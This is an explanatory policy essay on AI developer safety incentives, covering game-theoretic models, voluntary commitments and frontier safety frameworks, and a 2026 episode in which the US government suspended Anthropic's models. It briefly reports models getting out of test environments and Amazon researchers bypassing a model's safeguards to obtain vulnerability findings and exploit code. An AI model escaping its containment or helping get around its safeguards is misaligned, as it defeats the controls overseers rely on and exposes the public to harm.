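Correia da Fonseca and colleagues built a model to test whether the media alone could make developers careful. Developers earn money when users adopt their products, but safe products cost more to make. Users can adopt every product, refuse every product, follow an outlet that guesses at random, or pay for an outlet that investigates. Strategies that earn more become more common over time.

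In one of the paper's settings, each adoption earns the developer 0.4 and safety costs it 0.1. The investigative outlet judges 90% of developers correctly. A user who follows it therefore adopts a safe product 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, a difference worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the developer. Other users treat safe and unsafe products alike, so they give no reward for safety. If x is the share of users who follow the investigative outlet, safety pays when

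0.32x > 0.1,

or when at least about 31% of users follow it.

Users gain 0.4 from a safe product, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one and pay 0.05 for the investigative outlet. If a share y of developers are safe, following the outlet is worth 0.44y − 0.13 on average, adopting everything is worth 1.2y − 0.8, and refusing everything is worth 0. As y rises, the best choice shifts from refusing everything to following the outlet, and then to adopting everything.

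| Share of developers who are safe | Users' best choice | Consequence for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Refuse every product | Safety earns nothing |
| 30% to 88% | Follow the investigative outlet | Safety pays if enough users do so |
| Above 88% | Adopt every product | Cutting corners pays |

Once nearly all products are safe, users therefore stop paying for investigations, and developers start making unsafe products, which makes investigations worth paying for again. Some of the researchers' simulations repeated this cycle, while others got stuck with users refusing every product and no developer making safe ones. In a similar setting, simulations got stuck this way from 38.6% of more than a million starting points. Smaller simulated populations, in which players occasionally tried a strategy at random, could escape this state.

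Publicity cannot make safety worthwhile for developers when reporting is too inaccurate or too expensive, or when safety costs too much. With 60% accuracy in the example, the reward for safety is at most 0.08, less than its cost of 0.1, even if every user follows the outlet. With 90% accuracy, the reward is at most 0.32, so safety that costs more than that is still not worthwhile.

The model assumes that unsafe products harm only their users, so it fits a chatbot that gives its user bad medical advice better than it fits the dangers that most worry frontier developers. A customer who buys an AI model that would also help a stranger make a weapon loses nothing directly, and so has less reason to pay for the investigation. The researchers acknowledge that harms to society would need a substantially different model. They also leave out biased reporting and users who hear from several outlets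 at once.

### Promises with a penalty attached

A company can also ask others to punish it if it breaks a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such promises in a race between pairs of developers. In the model, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability r. The prize for winning is much larger than any earnings along the way.

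Two careless developers finish sooner, so they earn 1.5(1 − r) times as much per round as two careful ones. They do better by both being careful if r is above about 33%. But a developer that might meet either type of rival considers more than that. Against a careful rival it can expect half the prize by being careful, and against a careless one it gets nothing. Carelessness brings the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, in each case multiplied by 1.5(1 − r). If both types are equally common, care is the better choice only when

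0.5 > 1.5(1 − r) × 1.5,

which requires r to be above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers tend to be careless although they would all earn more by being careful.

Punishing every careless developer can solve this, but when r is below 33%, it also deters risk-taking from which the developers collectively gain. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise to be careful, and allowed punishment only of those that broke the promise. At moderate risk, the most successful strategy was to promise, be careful with others that had promised, slow down any of them that cheated, and be careless against everyone else. A developer that refuses to promise can't exploit a rival using this strategy, because the rival will race against it.

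The punishment for breaking a promise has to be effective. The promises worked well when a developer could slow a cheat considerably without losing much speed itself. When punishing a cheat slowed both developers equally, some developers signed and then cheated. Results were similar when an outside institution punished cheats instead of the rival, though a weaker penalty again left more unsafe behaviour when the risk was moderate.

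These findings support promises that depend on what a rival does, provided that cheating has consequences. They offer weaker support for letting companies opt out. In the model, carelessness counts as socially desirable when the two developers gain from it on average, even if there is a 30% chance of disaster. If a disaster also harms the public, there are many more races in which no developer should be free to opt out.

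### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The first major promises to a government had no such penalty. In July 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a model). They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, publish models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to social problems. They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

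*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on them. The scores are based only on what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed 76% of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

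The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). Scores varied just as much between promises.

| What companies promised | Average score or share of companies |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
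| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share non-public information with government | 13% |

(The paper also gives 22.9% for protecting weights, but 17% fits the company scores it reports.)

The results are roughly what one would expect if companies kept the promises that were least burdensome. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. The score for AI-generated content is high partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically, although the other half still averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving a government institute access to their models for testing.

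A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because Wang and colleagues measured public evidence and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. A high score may reflect what a company was already doing before it signed. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the companies that signed two months later averaged 45%, and the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the White House wanted. Without a record of what each company was doing beforehand, nobody can tell how much the commitments changed. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies publish that evidence.

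In May 2024, companies made a much more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul. Twenty of them eventually agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they could not, they promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all", though each company chooses its own thresholds.

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), had still not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul promise to check and probably the easiest to keep, so a 60% success rate is not encouraging.

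### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies did publish against 65 weighted criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure what the documents promise, and a company may be more or less careful in practice.

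A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. This is some evidence against a race to the top, because companies copied the practice of publishing a framework but mostly did not copy one another's strongest provisions. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could draw on other industries' long experience with governance, so a lack of technical knowledge is a poor excuse for the gap.

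Seven of the twelve frameworks did not provide for any internal audit. None included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. When a framework mentioned pausing development, the company usually said that it "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and left the final decision to its executives. Such wording makes it almost impossible to show that a company has broken its promise, and so reduces the damage a breach could do to its reputation.

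Some promises became vaguer. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might share fuller documents with them. Google DeepMind had defined one danger as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. It later dropped both the number and the dates. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have learned that an earlier promise was badly designed, but neither company clearly justified these changes.

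The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers companies' conduct as well as their frameworks, also found low standards. In its July 2025 edition, the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

Making a framework legally binding can lead a company to write a second, more cautious one. California's law allows fines for companies that break their own published frameworks, and regulators in some places may also treat a broken promise as deception. Companies therefore have good reason to promise less in a document that a court might read. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

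### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several companies have reserved the right to relax their standards if competitors are less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to first confirming that the danger had really changed, announcing the adjustment, and keeping its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Stelling and colleagues found related provisions at Google DeepMind, which may consider how much risk its model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released, and at Meta, whose threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

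A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if anyone can already use a rival's model to plan a cyberattack, withholding a similar model prevents little harm and loses the careful company customers. The argument is weaker when the danger is that developers lose control of a model, because each additional uncontrollable model can cause a separate disaster.

These clauses also let standards fall more easily than they rise. Suppose three companies each require safeguards at level 10 but will accept one level above the weakest rival's. If one drops to 5, the other two may drop to 6. None of the clauses requires them to go back up if the first company improves. OpenAI's condition that it stay ahead of its rival slows the fall, but the least careful company still strongly influences the rest.

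Before its February 2026 revision, Anthropic's safety policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". Version 3.0 went further and ended the promise to pause development even if competitors did not. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

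Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. A board member described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The comparison is apt because Ulysses had himself tied to the mast expecting that he would want to break free when the temptation was strongest.

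Anthropic's reasoning resembles the successful strategy in Han and colleagues' model, in which a company takes care if, and only if, its rival has promised to do the same. But a company following that strategy also punishes rivals that break the promise. Anthropic had no such agreement with a rival and no means of punishing one that broke it. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which contains no exception for cases where a rival has already released a dangerous model.

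In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced regular risk reports with outside review and a public roadmap of safety goals. It also began to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The roadmap gives outsiders something to check. In February 2026 the company aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as participants in its public reward programme do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October. But the company chose the goal, judged the result and can change later goals. By August it had also revised the policy's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

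Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke its promise, but argues that people had relied on that promise and that future cooperation will be harder. The earlier two-company example shows how this could happen. Each company is careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. If a broken promise lowers a company's confidence from 70% to 60%, it goes fast, even though the technology hasn't changed. In a companion article, Mowshowitz describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

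On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This supports the company's claim that it dropped the rule without giving up the aim. But rivals and the public must rely on the company's judgement about when the pause should end, whereas the original policy would at least have given them a standard to hold it to.

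### The White House accord of 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments. On September 29, President Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Press reports use either half of this title, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* shows that both names refer to one document. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Elon Musk) signed for their companies, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

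The text, quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
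- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

The accord addresses some of the weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues had found. Of the six signatories, only OpenAI had a framework that clearly provided for a board risk committee, and none scored above 25% for internal audit. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but said it leaves questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

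Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it contains no consequences for breaches and lets companies define safety for themselves. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert, noted that it neither defines key terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them, Nautilus reported. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it also establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits while meeting very different standards.

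Wang and colleagues had found much the same faults in the 2023 commitments. The accord also omits the most expensive measure under discussion, slower development, which Amodei had called for only weeks earlier and Altman and Musk had publicly supported. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

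### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries adopted self-regulation after disasters, with very different results. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In the late 1980s the main American chemical trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes for health, safety and the environment. During its first decade the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies for poor performance.

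Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members' plants with those of other chemical companies using official data on toxic emissions, allowing for differences in size and type of production. Members polluted more on average than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly. This is probably because companies with poor records gained most from the programme's good reputation and could benefit from it without changing much. Companies that sign and cheat do well in Han and colleagues' model for the same reason.

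Later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than similar non-member plants, but that members had fewer industrial accidents. An accident can destroy a company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Shared codes and advice may have helped companies protect themselves, even though the programme failed to make them protect others. If the same holds for AI, voluntary standards are likely to do more to prevent the theft of a company's model than to prevent harm to other people.

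American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every operator of a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Teams that include experienced staff from other operators inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how its president discussed the grades with all the chief executives at a closed annual meeting. An executive whose plant had a bad grade had to face peers who understood what it meant and feared that another accident anywhere would close their own plants.

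INPO's inspectors also had the backing of more powerful institutions. The industry's mutual insurer required membership and took INPO's grades into account, so a poor grade could cost a plant's owner money. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this peer pressure had little effect until the commission closed the plant in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

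American reactors ran more reliably and with fewer emergency shutdowns in the years after INPO's creation. Government regulation became stricter in the same period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to INPO. But INPO had inspectors who could recognise bad practice, a common grading scale, and consequences for a low grade, all of which Responsible Care lacked.

The 2026 accord provides AI companies with outside evaluators and reports to their boards, but it has no common grade, no insurer that charges more for a bad grade, and no regulator required to act on one. Competition would also make INPO hard to copy. In INPO's early years, most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing another utility's engineers how they ran a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers. They are reluctant to show their intellectual property to embedded evaluators,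 and would be even more reluctant to show it to a competitor's inspectors.

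## Legal restrictions on releasing and using models

American nuclear inspectors had influence partly because a government agency could close a reactor. No US law gives the government a comparable power designed for AI models. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market for nineteen days. The episode shows how frontier developers respond when a government forbids a release instead of making it more expensive.

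### Forbidding a release and charging for it

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished between two ways in which the law discourages harm. A price is what people pay to do something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. A tax on risky releases would be a price, and a developer would release a model if it still expected to profit after paying the tax. With a ban, lawmakers have already decided that the release should not happen, and they try to set a sanction that outweighs any likely gain.

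Suppose officials estimate that releasing a model will do $1 billion of harm to other people, and charge the developer that amount. A developer that expects to earn $3 billion pays and goes ahead, while one that expects $500 million does not. Both results are sensible if the estimate is right. If the true harm is $10 billion, the first release still goes ahead and leaves society $7 billion worse off. A ban would have prevented that loss, but if the harm really was $1 billion, it would have prevented a gain of $2 billion.

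Cooter concluded that prices work better when officials can measure the harm, and sanctions work better when officials can more easily say what conduct is acceptable. Both are difficult for frontier AI. Nobody can reliably estimate how much harm a model will do by helping people make weapons, which is a reason to prefer sanctions to prices. But officials and developers also disagree about how good a model's safeguards need to be, which makes acceptable conduct hard to define.

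### How restrictions change earlier decisions

Most legal restrictions apply at or near a model's release. A developer that expects one may still change its plans months earlier.

| Restriction | What the developer faces | What it has reason to do earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No lawful way to go ahead | Drop the project, or keep the model just outside the legal definition |
| Licence | No release until an official agrees | Collect the evidence that officials will want |
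| Review before release | Outsiders examine the model, with or without power to stop it | Finish a testable version sooner |
| Recall order | Withdrawal of a model already in use | Keep an older model ready and learn to cut off some users without cutting off all |
| Waiting period | A fixed delay, whatever the tests find | Start the clock early and plan other work for the gap |

A government review may delay a release by less than the length of the review. If a company needs 20 days for its own final tests and a 30-day review starts at the same time, the release is delayed by only 10 days. A compulsory 30-day wait after the company's tests would delay it by the full 30.

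The threat of a recall can encourage more testing, but only if developers know what would trigger one. Suppose a recall would cost a company $500 million and extra testing costs $20 million. If the company knows the criteria, the tests might lower the chance of a recall from 10% to 4%, which saves $30 million on average. If the criteria are secret, the company has to guess what to test for, and the same tests might lower the chance only to 9%. That saves $5 million on average, so the company would skip the tests.

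Recall orders don't work on open-weight models because anyone can keep a copy. A government that wants to control these models has to act before they are released.

### The executive order of June 2

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

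Agencies also had to design a voluntary review in which developers could ask whether a model still in development was covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Developers would work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The government's access would come before the release to those partners, so the public might have to wait longer than 30 days.

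The order said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. But the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

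### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

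On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times (2026) reported. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

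The order covered foreign nationals in any country, including those who worked at Anthropic. A company can usually estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but not their citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Guessing which users were American would have risked criminal penalties.

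The US government and Anthropic disagree about whether the controls on Fable 5 were necessary. A White House official described them as a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

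The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Export law allows the Commerce Department to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably does not count as a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

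The rules on releases to foreigners within the country exempt the machine-readable form of software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This exemption weakens a reply the department could make, that users can collect a model's answers and train a copy on them (distillation). A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on similar grounds, while Anthropic complied with it. An order of doubtful legality can still change what a company does if reaching an agreement is faster than going to court.

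### The return of the models

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Anthropic could again provide Mythos to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable remained, so for a few days nobody could use it, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos.

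The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to the Hindustan Times.

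Unlike the White House accord signed three months later, these promises have a penalty attached. But the phrase about circumstances weakens the incentive to keep them, because Anthropic could lose its models again even if it does everything it promised. Suppose the chance of new controls is 30% if the company breaks its promises and 20% if it keeps them. Breaking them then adds 10 percentage points to the risk, so if a shutdown costs $500 million, the company has a $50 million incentive to comply. The incentive would be $150 million if keeping the promises eliminated the risk.

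Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier stopped the technique more than 99% of the time, and that Fable would pass blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

On the available evidence, the order changed a developer's conduct very quickly but probably did little to improve security. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but according to the Atlantic Council, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government did not publicly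 disclose a specific threat.

A more useful result may be a common scale for such weaknesses, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a bypass on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, the company and the department could at least have argued about specific criteria.

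### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had expected to stagger the launch, but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had limited access at the government's request, and that this should not become the long-term default.

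The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the models while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

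A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is consistent with the executive order, but the same government had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that AI companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. If so, the request worked much like a licence requirement. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

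### Licensing without a licensing law

The government finished its voluntary framework in August but decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it used or who the trusted partners were. The framework applies to closed models that companies submit voluntarily and does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

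In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. He argues that the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it, and that its treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to any company that refuses. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that is usually friendlier to the technology industry, reached much the same conclusion.

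Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, that the government had still not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to American allies that test models themselves. A developer outside the framework therefore can't prepare for a review the way a drug company prepares for a clinical trial.

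Secrecy also makes abuse easier. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Conner gives no evidence that this has happened, and accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. But outsiders who don't know the criteria can't tell a security decision from a political one. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department acted.

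Fable was unavailable for nineteen days, about a tenth of the six months in which Anthropic's models earn most of their revenue. The damage to customers' trust may last longer. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reported that businesses had learned not to rely on American frontier models for anything essential, and that more of them were discussing open models as a fallback. The most capable open models are Chinese, and users can remove their safeguards. Kahn describes conversations and doesn't measure whether businesses switched, but if many did, the order would have moved them to models that are harder to control.

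Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knows the exact test can train its model to pass without making it safer, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help attackers. De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds and keeping the tests secret. American export rules for encryption took this approach for decades. They stated the key lengths that triggered a review, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

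The Atlantic Council article proposes a stricter process for emergencies. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to produce a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The article also warns that companies may tell government testers less if anything they share can lead to a shutdown. This risk is especially important in a voluntary system, which depends on companies choosing to share their problems.

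### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has reviewed generative AI services before launch if they are offered to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator also examines the service and can withhold approval. It reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

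Chinese developers have to consider the regulator's demands when they collect training data, long before there is a model to review. Under a 2024 technical standard, they must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of that data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. They also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

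These published numbers provide the clarity that critics say American criteria lack, but they do not make the system politically neutral. Much of the prohibited content is political, including anything that promotes the overthrow of the socialist system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that American officials who control releases could also demand concessions that restrict speech. Published criteria would make such demands easier to notice but would not prevent them, so limits on what officials may consider are just as important.

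China's rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without going through this process.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

An earlier shutdown affected only Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people there. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, told people too little about the collection and did not check users' ages. Unlike Anthropic three years later, OpenAI could sort users by location instead of citizenship, so it blocked ChatGPT only in Italy.

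In April, the authority published a list of conditions. OpenAI restored the service on April 28 after adding clearer privacy information, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training, and age checks. A regulator in a medium-sized market had obtained real changes in four weeks, but they were inexpensive and didn't require OpenAI to retrain its models.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries around the time of Italy's order against ChatGPT. The output of those in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks increased. The order therefore put more lasting pressure on OpenAI, which wanted to operate legally in Italy, than on users determined to reach ChatGPT.

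### Amodei's proposals for legislation

All of these measures focus on what a company offers to others, and largely miss models it keeps for its own use. In June 2026, just before the shutdown, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* still focused on releases. It proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would need independent tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

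By November, Amodei wanted the law to regulate more of a company's work. The five proposed principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of development across the whole frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, at least four times the experimental 14-day wait that Anthropic had adopted.

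Such a wait slows AI research most when the research is moving fastest. Suppose each model helps to build the next, and no useful work happens during the wait. If building a model takes 180 days, a 75-day wait reduces the number of new models from about two a year to 1.4. If AI has cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait reduces the number from about twelve a year to 3.5. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

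Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate over pacing. The main objection to a speed limit is that foreign developers would not have to wait. Amodei responds by proposing to combine the limit with safety talks with China and continued controls on chip exports. The plan therefore depends partly on whether those controls keep American developers far enough ahead that they can wait without falling behind.

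A waiting period could also delay safety research, since a new model may be as useful for finding flaws as for building its successor. Lawmakers could exempt safety work, but the same experiment often serves both purposes, and a company could label other research as safety work. An embedded evaluator could help check which research qualifies. Without one, outsiders would probably never learn that a company had started using a model on day 20 instead of day 60.

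An older objection to requiring testing and risk assessment is that regulators know too little to write good rules. Amodei partly agrees, and says Anthropic earlier supported only transparency laws because detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. The reply is that the dangers are now specific enough to test for. Another objection is that compulsory testing favours companies large enough to pay for it. A threshold based on computing power exempts most small developers, but it doesn't help a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

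The fifth principle, pacing the whole frontier, is the hardest to turn into law. A legal limit on progress needs a measure of progress, and companies will have a strong incentive to improve their models in ways the measure doesn't capture. Regulators could revise the measure as models change, but companies would then have less of the certainty they want from legislation.

### A ban on superintelligence

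Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Amodei's principles, by contrast, would let companies keep developing more capable models as long as they met certain conditions. The proposed ban resembles a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, which called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

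Amodei opposes stopping development altogether because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Supporters of a ban can reply that many of the benefits, such as better medicines, may not require superintelligence, and that an uncontrollable system would be a disaster whichever country built it.

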